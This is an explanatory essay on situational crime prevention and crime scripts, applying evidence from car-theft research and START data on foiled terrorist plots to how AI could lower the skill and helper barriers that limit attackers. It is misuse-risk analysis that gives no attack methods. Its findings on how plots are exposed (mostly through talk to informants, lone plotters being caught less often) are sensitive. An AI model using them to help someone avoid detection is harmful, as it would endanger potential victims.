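# How AI could remove the practical obstacles that limit harm from attackers

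## What keeps most attackers from doing more harm, and how can it be mapped?

Criminologists have mostly studied why some people turn to crime. Since the 1970s, a smaller group has studied how people commit crimes, including what steps a burglary or fraud involves, what each step requires, and where attempts tend to fail. Their field, situational crime prevention, aims to reduce crime by changing the circumstances in which it happens rather than the people who commit it.

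That work bears on artificial intelligence because crime, fraud, hacking and political violence are all laborious. An attacker needs some mix of skill, time, money, equipment and helpers. Some people who want to do harm lack these, give up partway, or are noticed while still struggling with an early step. Societies rely on this difficulty for protection, mostly without having decided to. An AI system that can do skilled work for an honest user can in principle do it for a dishonest one, which would remove some of that protection even if laws and security measures stayed the same. How much is lost depends on which steps used to stop attackers, and on whether AI can do those steps or only the steps before and after them.

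Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that norms, laws, police and intelligence services keep deliberate severe harm fairly rare, partly by making attacks impossible and partly by making them unattractive. Those institutions adapt slowly, and in the meantime AI models "disturb the existing misuse equilibrium". AI may give a user weapons expertise and "a large workforce", so that the user needs fewer other people. It may also help attackers avoid detection, but the researchers think it may equally help the people looking for them, and they leave the question open. They judged at the time that existing models did not yet meaningfully add to anyone's ability to cause severe harm.

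A little over a year later, the security technologist Bruce Schneier described something already under way, at least for computer crime. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier, 2026) says that for most of history, having the skill to do a thing and being able to do it were the same, until computers separated them. When members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, they were boasting a little, but they were also experts. Unlike them, "script kiddies" ran attack tools that other people had written and understood very little of what the tools did. Schneier thinks AI widens this gap much faster, since most current systems, and not only the most advanced, can carry out cyberattacks automatically, although they still do better when skilled people use them.

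### Natural and designed friction

Friction is the skill, time, money, labour, coordination or exposure that an attack requires of the attacker. It is designed if someone put it there for security and natural otherwise.

The weight of a television set is natural friction, because it makes the set harder to steal even though manufacturers did not intend it to. Burglary rose in the United States and western Europe during the 1960s and 1970s, as transistors and plastics made household electronics light enough to carry off. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998), a report for the British Home Office, cites a finding that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale that year. This is a correlation between trends in decades when much else was changing, and lighter televisions probably don't explain the whole rise. Felson and Clarke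 also attribute part of it to more women taking full-time jobs, which left more homes empty by day. Still, the example shows how natural friction disappears as a side effect of changes that most people welcome.

A steering-column lock is designed friction, because it exists only to make a car harder to steal. *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, a one-page guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing for people who work on crime problems, lists it first.

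The difference between designed and natural obstacles matters because somebody is responsible for a designed obstacle and has a reason to notice when thieves learn to beat it, while nobody was responsible for a natural one like the weight of televisions. Most designed obstacles also depend partly on natural ones. A lock delays a thief only for as long as defeating it takes skill or time, so a technology that supplies the skill weakens both kinds of obstacle at once.

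Schneier argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long process of acquiring such skills also instils a moral code. People who get the ability without the training are often outsiders whom no professional community has shaped. He offers no figures for this, and years of study may instead screen out people who are impulsive or whom their teachers distrust. On either account, slow training gives some unplanned protection, which a faster route to the same skills would bypass.

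### Why friction stops people at all

Friction protects people only if offenders respond to it. Ronald Clarke and Derek Cornish developed the rational choice perspective in the 1980s on the working assumption that they do. On this view, offenders act to benefit themselves and weigh effort, risk and reward. The theory doesn't require them to reason carefully. Felson and Clarke describe a typical offender who thinks before he acts, "even if only for a moment", with poor information and a few drawbacks and benefits in mind. He pays more attention to the chance that someone will stop him on the spot than to a prison sentence years away, which is one reason small, immediate obstacles can matter so much.

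Some evidence suggests that ordinary people respond to opportunity in this way, but it concerns small misdeeds. In the 1920s, American researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about having cheated and steal coins, and only a few children resisted every temptation. Other researchers scattered stamped, addressed letters in the street and found that passers-by were less likely to post the ones containing money. Felson and Clarke rely on both experiments, but neither shows that would-be bombers respond to opportunity in the same way. Establishing that would require evidence about serious crimes.

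Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson's routine activity theory, published in 1979, holds that a predatory crime requires a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian to coincide in time and space. The guardian is seldom a police officer. A neighbour, doorman or co-worker can deter an offender just by being present, usually without knowing it. Crime can therefore rise without any increase in the number of offenders if targets become easier to reach or guardians are absent more often. The theory fits street crime and burglary better than internet crime, where a fraudster is never physically near the victim and a guardian has to be someone like the bank clerk who asks what a transfer is for.

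Felson and Clarke point out that a store that makes shoplifting easy increases theft both by drawing more people into stealing and by making each thief more efficient. AI can increase harm in the same two ways by giving attackers uplift, meaning extra success, speed or scale beyond what was possible without it. A novice may attempt attacks that only experts could carry out before, or an expert may carry out ten times as many.

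### The crime script

To find the practical obstacles in a particular type of crime, criminologists write a crime script, a step-by-step account of how the crime unfolds from preparation to aftermath. In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), Cornish took the idea from cognitive science, where Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had studied how people and computers could understand stories. Their favourite example was the restaurant script: enter, wait for a table, get the menu, order, eat, get the bill, pay, leave. Anyone who has eaten out knows these steps, so a story can skip most of them and still make sense.

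Cornish kept the theatrical vocabulary. A script is divided into scenes and has a cast, props such as tools and vehicles, and locations. Scripts also exist at several levels of generality. The restaurant script includes a fast-food track and a more formal track, with different rules about who carries the tray. Similarly, theft of property includes robbery, which includes robbery from the person, which includes subway mugging. Subway mugging is a "track", the level at which Cornish thought prevention should normally start. The most general level is what he called the universal script, a sequence of preparation, entry, waiting for or creating the right conditions, the act itself, its aftermath and exit. Analysts can use it as a checklist to find gaps in the evidence, such as when they have nothing to write under "preparation".

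Cornish stresses that crime scripts differ from the script for a restaurant meal, which the staff want the customer to complete. Offenders work in a hostile environment, and some of the people involved are reluctant or unwitting, so crime scripts mainly have to deal with overcoming obstacles.

His best-known worked example is joyriding, which means stealing a car for the pleasure of driving it. The version below follows the simplified table in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Understand the crime from beginning to end* but leaves out the thief's methods.

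| Scene | What the offender has to manage | Preventive measure |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Find equipment and a companion | Control sales of specialist equipment |
| Entering the setting | Get into the car park | Barriers, attendants, few entrances |
| Enabling conditions | Wait about without attracting notice | Cameras or regular patrols |
| Selecting a target | Settle on a car | Visible protection on tempting vehicles |
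| Completing the theft | Take the car | Cameras, better sightlines, alarms, immobilisers |
| Leaving the setting | Get out of the car park | Attendants or exit barriers |
| Aftermath | Use the car and get rid of it | Vehicle tracking, vehicle curfew schemes, watching dumping sites |

The theft itself takes up one of the seven rows. Different people also control different rows. A shopkeeper can act on the first, the owner of the car park on several in the middle, a car manufacturer on the fifth, and the police on the last. Cornish wanted the scenes written out because someone can intervene at every scene the offender must get through. Designers of preventive measures, working from patchy information, had tended to concentrate on a few, such as the choice of target. Because their job was detection, the police knew more about how thieves disguised stolen cars than about how to prevent the theft.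 Criminal offences can also be matched to scenes; conspiracy and "going equipped", for example, apply to scenes that come before any theft.

Cornish also proposed studying how crimes fail on their own. He called these failures "natural", especially when poor planning caused them. He listed possible breakdowns for one kind of car theft and urged researchers to ask offenders about attempts they had abandoned or botched. For any crime, a good list of this kind would be the closest available thing to a map of natural friction. It would show the bottlenecks, the steps that are especially hard or costly for the attacker.

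Defenders look for chokepoints, which differ slightly from bottlenecks. A chokepoint is a place where defenders can stop many attacks because attackers cannot easily avoid it. Cornish noticed that unrelated crimes depend on the same local services, including buyers for stolen goods, money laundering and forged paperwork. Such a service may be easy for an offender to use, so it need not be a bottleneck, but it can still be a good place to intervene. Computer-security specialists describe the ordered stages of a cyberattack as an attack chain, a concept similar to the script.

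In Cornish's terms, much of the worry about AI concerns the cast, meaning the people a crime requires. Complex crimes require many people, props and places, and different people often carry out different scenes. In the professional trade in stolen cars, for instance, people have to steal the car, hide it, disguise it, find a buyer and hand it over. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. It could take over some of the roles that consist of knowing, writing or searching, but it cannot supply physical necessities such as a garage to hide the car in.

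### Five things a defender can change

For any scene in a script, a defender has five broad options, according to the scheme that Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, drew up. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime uses it in university teaching material, as UNODC's *25 Opportunity reducing techniques*, with examples that are nearly all mundane:

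- increase the effort, with anti-robbery screens or tamper-proof packaging;
- increase the risk, for instance through neighbourhood watch;
- reduce the reward, as when a security firm moves bullion in unmarked trucks;
- reduce provocations, which can mean no more than efficient queues and polite staff;
- remove excuses, by setting clear rules in something like a rental agreement.

The last two headings, provocations and excuses, seem out of place beside the others and were added later. The scheme began with effort, risk and reward. By 1997 Clarke's version had 16 techniques and a fourth heading, for excuses. Richard Wortley then objected that situations don't only offer opportunities to people who already want to offend, but can also create the wish by prompting, pressuring or provoking someone, or by making the act seem permissible. Cornish and Clarke added a fifth heading, for provocations,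 but conceded little else. They replied that one opportunity is enough for a person who is ready to offend, whereas most provocations have to work on someone repeatedly, over a long time, in a place that is hard to leave, such as a prison. They admitted that they could not say how many offenders are provoked in this way.

Cornish and Clarke sketched three types of offender to organise the dispute. The predatory offender has decided to offend and is looking for means. The mundane offender has scruples but can set them aside with an easy excuse. The provoked offender had no plan to offend until something in the situation prompted him. They call the sketch crude, but it helps in thinking about AI. Means that are easier to obtain are of immediate use to the predatory type. AI may affect the mundane type differently, by reducing the need for human accomplices. Someone who needs an accomplice has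 to tell another person what he intends, and that person may be shocked, refuse or talk. Shah and colleagues note that automation makes a bad actor less dependent on human assistance. Needing fewer helpers means less effort spent finding them, fewer occasions for second thoughts and fewer people who might report the plan.

### What scripts leave out

Crime scripts draw heavily on what offenders tell researchers, and the offenders researchers can find are often the ones the police have caught. Cornish saw that sampling would be a problem and that novices and experts would describe different crimes. People who gave up at the first obstacle never became offenders, so nobody interviews them. A script built from completed crimes will therefore tend to understate how much crime the early steps prevent.

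The quality of scripts is also uneven. *Crime scripting* (Dehghanniri and Borrion, 2021), a systematic review of how researchers used the method for more than two decades after Cornish's paper, confirms that it has grown steadily more popular, but agreement on how to do it has not kept pace. Two analysts who watch the same footage of a robbery can produce different scripts, and many scripts focus so closely on the offender that they barely mention victims and bystanders, although according to routine activity theory a bystander may decide the outcome.

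Analysts also have to decide how much detail a script should hold. Cornish illustrated how a crime can vary with a row of cubes on an axle, where each cube is a scene and each face is a different way of playing it. Five scenes with two versions each give 2⁵, or 32, routes to the same result. Ten decision points with three options each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and a crime with that many routes may be closer to improvisation than to a script. Cornish answered that offenders settle on a few tried combinations, and that analysts should start from specific cases and generalise late. That seems like good advice, but it means each script takes a lot of work to produce and covers a narrow range of crimes.

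The most serious limit of a script, where AI is concerned, is that it describes past methods. Offenders learn, swap accounts of what went wrong and borrow techniques from other crimes. Some turn elsewhere when a defender blocks them, which criminologists call displacement. Writing about car crime in 1994, Cornish warned that techniques change so fast that even grouping similar cases into a track would be tentative. The row of cubes is more useful here than the finished script because it includes routes that nobody is taking yet. Some of those routes don't work, but others do and have just been too much trouble, such as a fraud that requires a separate, well-informed letter to every victim.

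## Does making a crime harder prevent it, or only move it?

When situational crime prevention was new, critics objected that blocked offenders would commit their crimes elsewhere. In 2012, Ronald Clarke recalled how contentious his work on it with colleagues at the British Home Office had been. If the critics were right, obstacles would affect who becomes a victim but not how many people do. Removing those obstacles, with AI or by other means, would then add little to the number of victims.

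Car theft is a good test of whether making a crime harder prevents it or only moves it, because we can compare cars with and without an engine immobiliser. This electronic device keeps the engine from starting unless the right key is present. The European Union required one in every new car from 1998, but Hyundai and Kia went on selling millions of cars without one in the United States.

### Adding an obstacle

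Car theft in the United Kingdom fell by two-thirds from the mid-1990s. In *The effectiveness of vehicle security devices*, Farrell, Tseloni and Tilley (2011) tried to work out how much individual devices had contributed. They gave each combination of devices a Security Protection Factor, which is how many times less likely thieves were to steal a car with that combination than a car with no security. Central locking plus an immobiliser, often with an alarm as well, scored up to 25.

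That figure probably overstates the devices' effect. Cars with good security are mostly newer, and a car's risk of theft changes with its age regardless of its security. Survey data are also less reliable because many owners don't know which security devices their car has. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) point out in *The Engine Immobilizer* that the 2006–07 British Crime Survey showed immobilisers in 46% of cars, when the true share must have been at least 70%.

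The two Dutch economists found a cleaner comparison in the European rule itself. Between 1994 and 1998 the share of new cars in the Netherlands with an immobiliser rose from about 20% to 100%. Whether a car had one therefore depended mostly on when the factory built it, and very little on how careful its owner was or how much thieves wanted it. Van Ours and Vollaard took Dutch records of stolen cars from 1995 to 2008, chose 24 common models, and estimated an equation that in words reads:

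log of theft rate = β × (share of cars with an immobiliser) + calendar year + age of car + model + year of manufacture + error

The middle terms account for anything that made theft more or less common in a particular year, for cars of a particular age, and so on. The economists could still isolate β, the effect of the device, because the device became standard in different models in different years. They estimated that it cut a car's risk of theft by 72%.

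They also found some displacement. Once cars with immobilisers were on the market, the theft rate of older cars without them was about 26% higher. They subtracted that from 72% to get a net reduction of 46%, which would mean that roughly a third of the benefit to protected cars was offset by more thefts of unprotected ones. The subtraction is crude, since the two percentages apply to different groups of cars and the 26% estimate is imprecise. In the published version, *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), they gave a net reduction of 40% and calculated that manufacturers had to fit the device to 34 cars, at 50 euros each, to prevent one theft.

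Some thieves in the Netherlands did move to old cars, so the critics were partly right, but most of the reduction in theft remained. Some of the displacement was temporary, because thieves could target old cars only while there were old cars left. Motorcycle theft, the most obvious substitute, declined throughout the period.

Estimates for other countries also suggest that immobilisers reduced theft, but they differ on how much. The Home Office's *Reducing criminal opportunity* credits immobilisers with 25 to 50% of the fall in stolen vehicles up to 2013. In the United States, Graham Farrell and his colleagues used data on more than 140,000 vehicle thefts to compare cars with factory-fitted immobilisers to a matched group. The University of Leeds' *The Great American Car Crime Decline*, which describes their study, explains that theft fell slowly there because owners replace only about 10%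 of cars each year.

The evidence on house locks is weaker. Tseloni, Thompson and colleagues (2017), in *The effectiveness of burglary security devices*, used crime survey data for England and Wales from 2008 to 2012 and found that door and window locks, combined with outside lights or security chains, gave at least 20 times the protection of no security. They also found that homes with only a burglar alarm did worse than homes with nothing. This is probably because people buy alarms after a burglary or because they own things worth stealing, rather than because alarms attract burglars. The same kind of bias could make the figure of 20 too high or too low. Vollaard and van Ours had earlier studied a Dutch rule that required built-in security in new homes, which avoids the problem of who chooses to buy locks. The rule lowered the risk of burglary by 26%, a much smaller effect but probably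 a more reliable estimate.

### Leaving the obstacle out

Immobilisers were standard on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia's 2015 model lines in the United States, compared with 96% for all other manufacturers combined, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), an analysis of insurance claims. The two makes had been easy to steal for years, but few people knew it, and before 2020 their owners claimed for theft at about the national average, which was under three claims a year for every 1,000 insured cars.

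Local groups found out first. In Milwaukee, teenagers began filming themselves stealing the cars in 2021, and thefts of the two makes rose by more than 2,500%. In June 2022, the videos suddenly became popular on social media nationwide.

*Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime* (Rollins, 2024) used that moment as a natural experiment, with monthly police counts from 60 large cities. It excluded Milwaukee, Los Angeles and Denver, where the knowledge had apparently spread earlier. Until June 2022, thefts of Hyundais and Kias had followed the same trend as thefts of other makes. Over the next 15 months they rose by 656% relative to other makes, from about 10 a month in an average city to about 75. Rollins estimates that there were about 64,000 additional thefts in total.

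Rollins tested whether existing car thieves had merely switched to easier cars, which would have reduced thefts of other makes. Rollins compared cities by how many Facebook friendships linked them to Milwaukee, since people in well-connected cities were more likely to see the videos. Thefts of Hyundais and Kias rose about 54% in well-connected cities relative to less connected ones, and thefts of other makes also rose, by 20%. Perhaps the police were overstretched, or people who had learned to steal one kind of car went on to try others.

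A larger sample of 825 police departments showed a similar pattern. In the first six months, vehicle thefts rose 22% more in well-connected places than elsewhere, with no matching drop in violent, drug or property crime. Arrests for vehicle theft rose 33% more among people aged 18 to 25 and 27% more among minors, but the effect disappeared among people aged 31 to 35. The monthly arrest figures are noisy, and the estimate for minors is especially noisy. Still, the pattern fits new people taking up car theft much better than it fits existing thieves switching to different cars.

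Insurers saw the same surge. Theft claims for the most at-risk Hyundais and Kias at times exceeded 37 a year per 1,000 insured cars, more than 12 times the national average.

*What the Kia-Hyundai Crime Wave Tells Us About the Long-Term Decline* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, uses the surge in Kia and Hyundai thefts to argue against theories that crime fell because people became better, such as those that credit the removal of lead from the environment. It argues that better people would not steal any make of car, and that people did not suddenly become worse in 2022. The argument is convincing about the surge but less conclusive about the long decline, which could have had several causes at once, including some that changed people.

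The videos offered an audience as well as know-how, and Rollins suspects that the new thieves mostly wanted attention from their peers rather than money. The sevenfold rise reflects both effects, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of know-how alone. An AI model that gave someone criminal instructions in a private conversation would supply the know-how without the audience, which might draw in fewer people. But it might also help with many different crimes, whereas the videos covered one weakness in two makes of car, and the police and the manufacturers could watch them too.

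In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering a free software update to make their cars harder to steal. The Highway Loss Data Institute compared updated and non-updated cars in 2023 and 2024, allowing for differences in model, location, driver and date. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. They also had 50% more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves damaged them before discovering that they could not take them. Some of the difference in thefts may be due to the owners, since drivers who bother to get an update may be more careful in other ways. But the extra vandalism suggests that much of it was due to the update, because vandalism claims would rise if thieves kept trying to steal updated cars and failing.

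The Highway Loss Data Institute (2024) had put the benefit of the update at 53%, but its estimate a year later was lower because claims also fell for cars without the update, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. By December 2024, annual theft claims for cars eligible for the update had fallen to nearly 11 per 1,000 for Hyundai and 10 for Kia, about 70% below their peak but still several times the national average.

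In December 2025 the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2025), which led a coalition of 35 attorneys general, announced a settlement with Hyundai and Kia and described the software fix as inadequate. According to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia*, the companies must provide free physical protection for eligible existing cars. They must also fit immobilisers, which most of their competitors had installed a decade earlier, in all future cars sold in the United States.

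### Where blocked offenders go

A blocked offender can move to another place, time or target, find another method, or commit a different crime. A burglar might try the next street. If a bank holds up a fraudster's transfer, he might ask the next victim for gift cards. But all of these changes take effort. Van Ours and Vollaard note that an offender usually exploits an opportunity he already knows, and learning another takes time.

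Prevention can also reduce crime against unprotected targets, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. One cause is that thieves can't tell which targets are protected. An immobiliser isn't visible from the pavement, so if enough cars have one, trying to steal any car becomes less worthwhile. In the Dutch data, the last cars built without standard immobilisers had lower theft rates than earlier ones, perhaps because they looked like the protected cars that followed, though Van Ours and Vollaard lacked the data to be sure. The fall in claims for Hyundais and Kias without the update may be another example, but the videos may also have become less popular.

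The most cited count comes from Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, who in 2009 reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention that allowed some check for these effects. They found displacement in 26% of the 574 observations in those evaluations, and diffusion of benefits in 27%. Where displacement occurred, it usually cancelled out only part of the gain.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* advises readers to treat these percentages as a general guide. It explains that two reviewers recorded whether each observation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The evaluations supplied more than five observations each on average, so the 574 observations are not independent tests. The percentages also don't measure how large the displacement was, only how often it occurred.

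In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) later systematically reviewed studies of police operations aimed at particular places. They concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that diffusion of benefits to nearby areas was more likely. In most cases crime also fell in the surrounding areas, though the reviewers could not test this pattern statistically.

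Evaluators in such studies usually look for displaced crime just outside the protected area, so they will not notice an offender who drives across the city, starts committing fraud online, or waits until the police have gone. They also count incidents without weighing their severity. If 99 shoplifters gave up and one turned to armed robbery, they would record a large drop in crime. These gaps may not matter much for ordinary theft, but they do for rare crimes with very many victims.

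National totals include crime that moves elsewhere in the same country, however far it moves. Insurance Business' *Auto theft falls 23%, but tech crimes rise* cites figures from the National Insurance Crime Bureau, an American industry body, showing that vehicle thefts fell by 16.7% in 2024 and by another 23% in 2025. Insurance Journal (2026) gives the bureau's figures for the share of those thefts that were Hyundais and Kias: 21% in 2023, 16% in 2024 and 14% in 2025. Together these figures imply that between 2023 and 2025 thefts of the two makes fell by about 57% and thefts of all other makes by about 30%. Many things besides the software update affected thefts. But if large numbers of the people who had been stealing Hyundais and Kias had switched to other cars, thefts of other cars should have risen rather than fallen.

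### The resourceful offender

By 2022, more people knew how to steal the Hyundais and Kias that thieves took that year, though the cars were no easier to steal than when they left the factory. This doesn't fit well with any account that treats opportunity as purely a feature of the situation, such as an unlocked door or an empty street.

Ekblom and Tilley (2000) argue in *Going equipped* that offenders can exploit a potential opportunity only if they have the resources to do so. An open third-floor window is an opportunity only for someone who has a ladder and is comfortable with heights. On this view, the number of criminal opportunities in a car park depends on the resources of the person visiting it.

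People can therefore create criminal opportunities by distributing resources, without changing the targets. A new tool, video, manual or AI system does this if it gives people a skill they lacked. Money, helpers and time also turn a potential opportunity into a real one, so AI agents, which can carry out work as well as explain it, may matter more than a source of instructions.

Van Ours and Vollaard report that the immobiliser was close to impossible to defeat in its first years, and that thieves took about ten years to find an effective technical way round it. Even then, the method required considerable preparation and technical knowledge, so the immobiliser still stopped occasional offenders after more skilled thieves could defeat it.

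Equipment with the necessary knowledge built in can remove that distinction, because its user no longer needs to understand the car. Insurance Business reports that American thieves are turning from break-ins to electronic methods. So far this shift has not reversed the overall decline in theft there, and it doesn't show that newcomers are using the electronic methods. But it means the protection measured in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008 may not last.

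Governments can restrict the tools used to steal cars as well as improving the cars. In Britain, the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed making it an offence to possess or supply electronic devices for use in vehicle theft. Such a ban makes it harder to complete the preparation scene of the crime script, before the thief reaches a car. Bans are more practical for specialised devices with few honest uses than for general-purpose computer programs.

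### Determined attackers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns common property crime, and many of the people who commit it are not very determined. The Americans who took up car theft after watching a video were mostly young and apparently wanted attention. If a video was enough to get them started, a small obstacle might well have stopped them. A person who has spent a year planning an attack for a political cause may react differently to an obstacle.

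The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler published evidence for the pessimistic view in a 1993 study of counter-terrorism measures. They found that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Attackers who wanted hostages, and did not much care whether they took them on an aeroplane, could take them elsewhere. Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman took the opposite view in *Outsmarting the Terrorists* (2006), arguing that terrorists, like other offenders, depend on reachable targets, weapons, tools and conditions that make an attack easier, so governments can use situational prevention against them.

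These positions are partly compatible, because a barrier that doesn't stop a group from attacking can still force it into an attack that is less harmful or more likely to fail. A barrier's effect also depends on how many alternatives the attacker would accept, which is different from how determined he is. Van Ours and Vollaard suggest that professional car thieves, who wanted fairly new cars to sell, would run out of easy targets within a few years, while joyriders could go on taking old ones. The professionals were surely more determined, but fewer cars suited them. By the same reasoning, an attacker who must get into one particular computer network is easier to block than one who will accept any network whose owner will pay a ransom.

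The effect of resources probably does carry over to ideologically motivated attackers. Ideology may make someone willing to try again after a failure, but he still needs skills such as chemistry or programming. Determined people who lack the necessary skills therefore potentially have the most to gain from a tool that provides those skills. We can learn very little from the studies of car theft about how many such people there are, because few people need much conviction to steal a car.

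## Where do violent plots break down, and does AI change that?

Terrorism researchers have counted plots that came to nothing as well as attacks, which gives some idea of what stops strongly motivated people. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), a brief from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, covers 121 jihadist plots to use violence inside the United States, from the World Trade Center bombing of February 1993 to 2017. Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson compiled it from public information.

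A plot counted as successful if the planned physical act took place, however many people it killed. It failed if the plotters made a mechanical mistake or changed their minds. It was foiled if someone else intervened, usually the FBI or local police but sometimes a relative or a member of the public. The labels can overlap, because a group may bungle one part of an attack and the police may stop another.

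Fifteen of the 121 plots succeeded completely and ten more succeeded in part. Outsiders wholly or partly foiled 99 of the plots (82%). The plotters' own mistakes and second thoughts played a part in only 16, and six plots failed completely without anyone intervening.

These figures may understate how often incompetence protects people, because when police arrest a man early in his plot, nobody finds out whether he would have botched the attack. Outsiders foiled 83 plots before any part of them had succeeded or failed, and many of those might have failed anyway.

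### Most plots come to light as talk

For 114 of the plots, the START team could work out when outsiders discovered the plot and how far it had progressed when it ended. Plotters don't always go through the stages in this order.

| Stage | Plots discovered at this stage | Plots that got no further than this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating the intention | 61 | 14 |
| Acquiring the means | 13 | 30 |
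| Practice and training | 1 | 2 |
| Plan laid out | 6 | 26 |
| Carrying out the attack | 30 | 42 |
| After the fact, for example through an unrelated arrest | 3 | – |

Outsiders discovered more than half of the plots when the plotters were telling someone what they intended, and about a quarter only once the attack was under way. Only 20 plots were first discovered during the three stages in between, when plotters acquire the means, practise and choose a target. These stages are laborious, but the work seldom exposed a plot by itself. Thirty plots ended while the plotters were acquiring the means, and in 21 of those cases the authorities had known about the plot since the plotters talked about their intentions.

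Of the foiled plots that START classified, 36% failed mainly because of surveillance and 29% because of informants. Tip-offs from the community account for another 14% and tip-offs from families for 3%, or 16 plots in total. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) reached a compatible conclusion from an earlier and broader collection of 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets. It argues that conventional law enforcement stops most plots, especially domestic ones, and that imaginative analysis by intelligence agencies stops few.

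A plotter who talks to nobody is therefore much harder to find. Two-thirds of the plots in the START data involved only one person, but the team classed just 14% as the work of "lone wolves". It defined a lone wolf as someone who has no direct outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with fellow plotters or with people he takes for sympathisers. Of the plots by definite or possible lone wolves, 63% had at least some success, compared with 21% of all plots.

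Part of that gap comes from how "lone wolf" is defined. A man who mistakes an undercover officer for a fellow believer no longer counts as one, so the category leaves out many of the people informants catch. Someone working alone may also choose a simpler attack, which has fewer steps where he could be noticed. The figures fit the idea that contact with other people exposes a plot, but they don't measure how much less likely a given plotter would be to get caught without it.

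A recent case shows how one member can expose a whole group. In June 2026 federal prosecutors charged a man in Washington state with conspiring to attack government officials at a public event at the White House. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, in *Belfair, Washington, man arrested by FBI in connection to planned attack* (2026), police first heard of the plot when the parents of another alleged member, in Ohio, reported their son's purchases and online activity. Investigators then used phone data and messages to find the others, who called off the plan after the first arrests. The prosecutors have yet to prove any of this. One of those arrested said the group wanted to bring down the US government, so this weakness evidently isn't limited to jihadists, although researchers have far less data on plots motivated by other ideologies.

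### How far to trust the counts

Stings inflate the share of plots counted as foiled. In a sting, undercover officers pose as the helpers a plotter lacks, and they may give him a weapon that doesn't work. Authorities let 12 of the plots they had discovered at the talking stage run to the final step, mostly through stings. Critics call some of these cases entrapment, and some of the plotters might never have found real help.

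If we leave out every plot that START attributes mainly to an informant, the foiled share only drops from 82% to about 77%. If we make the pessimistic assumption that all the surveillance cases were stings too, and leave them out as well, the share is still about 63%.

A bigger problem, which crime scripts share, is that the data leave out people who found an attack too difficult and quietly gave up. Some of them lacked skills that an AI system might supply. Counting them would raise the share of plots that fail above START's figure and lower the shares that succeed or that police foil.

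The count also gives every plot the same weight. A man who boasted to an informant counts as much as a team with weapons and a planned date, so the 82% doesn't mean that the authorities prevented 82% of the potential deaths. The researchers relied on public sources and acknowledge that intelligence agencies may know of other plots.

Definitions differ between datasets as well. *Failed and Foiled Islamic Terrorist Plots Targeting Military Personnel* (Gruenewald, 2020) draws on 333 non-fatal plots in the United States between 2001 and 2020, far more than START found over a longer period. Gruenewald calls a plot "failed" if it ended in its final stages, even if police stopped it, and "foiled" if it ended earlier, even if the plotter gave up. A plot abandoned during planning is therefore "foiled" in Gruenewald's dataset but "failed" in START's. Only 12% of Gruenewald's plots reached the final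 stages, though, so both datasets suggest that most unsuccessful plots end early.

In *Plots, Attacks, and the Measurement of Terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley (2025) use the term "plot attrition" for the tendency of plots to derail, whether because police intervene or for other reasons. Political scientists usually count only the attacks that take place, then look for conditions that predict them. This method makes a country whose police stop more plots appear to have less terrorism, even if just as many people are plotting. In their analysis of European jihadism, Hegghammer and Ketchley found that common research designs can give different results depending on whether the researcher counts plots or attacks. Adjusting for the strength of a state's security services did not solve the problem.

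AI's effect on political violence is hard to measure. If attacks rose next year, we could not tell from the number of attacks alone whether more people were plotting, plotters had become more competent, or police were catching a smaller share of them.

### What a chatbot could replace

All the plots in the START data predate today's chatbots, so any conclusion about AI is an inference from how plots used to break down. With AI, a plotter might need fewer helpers, as Shah and colleagues suggest, and might make fewer mistakes.

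Fewer helpers would mean fewer potential informants. If every plotter in the START data had done as well as the lone wolves, about three times as many plots would have had some success. That is far too high an estimate of AI's effect, for the reasons given above and because plotters may also confide in others for approval or company. A chatbot may provide some of that, but many people will still want it from another person.

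The possible gain to attackers from fewer mistakes looks smaller. If a chatbot had corrected every error in the START plots and persuaded every wavering plotter to continue, six more plots would have gone ahead, in addition to the 25 that at least partly succeeded. A few of the partial successes might have been worse, but police would still have foiled the remaining plots.

But this calculation assumes that the same people plot and that police catch them at the same rate, and either could change. The Kia and Hyundai videos drew new people into car theft, and easier planning might draw new people into violence, though most people have reasons for not killing that are unrelated to whether they know how. Quicker preparation would also leave less time for a parent or colleague to notice. And START doesn't consider the number of deaths when it classifies an attack as successful, so its data can't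 show whether better advice would make attacks deadlier.

### The company at the other end

A plotter who types his intentions into a commercial chatbot sends them to a company's servers. In the START data, most discoveries came through this kind of communication. A plotter who uses a chatbot instead of asking a person may therefore avoid one possible witness, but the company could still expose him if it reviews the conversations and passes them on.

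OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT for signs of violence. Automated systems flag conversations and accounts, and trained staff then read the flagged material in context. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. The company notifies police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, but it does not report most bans for violence to them.

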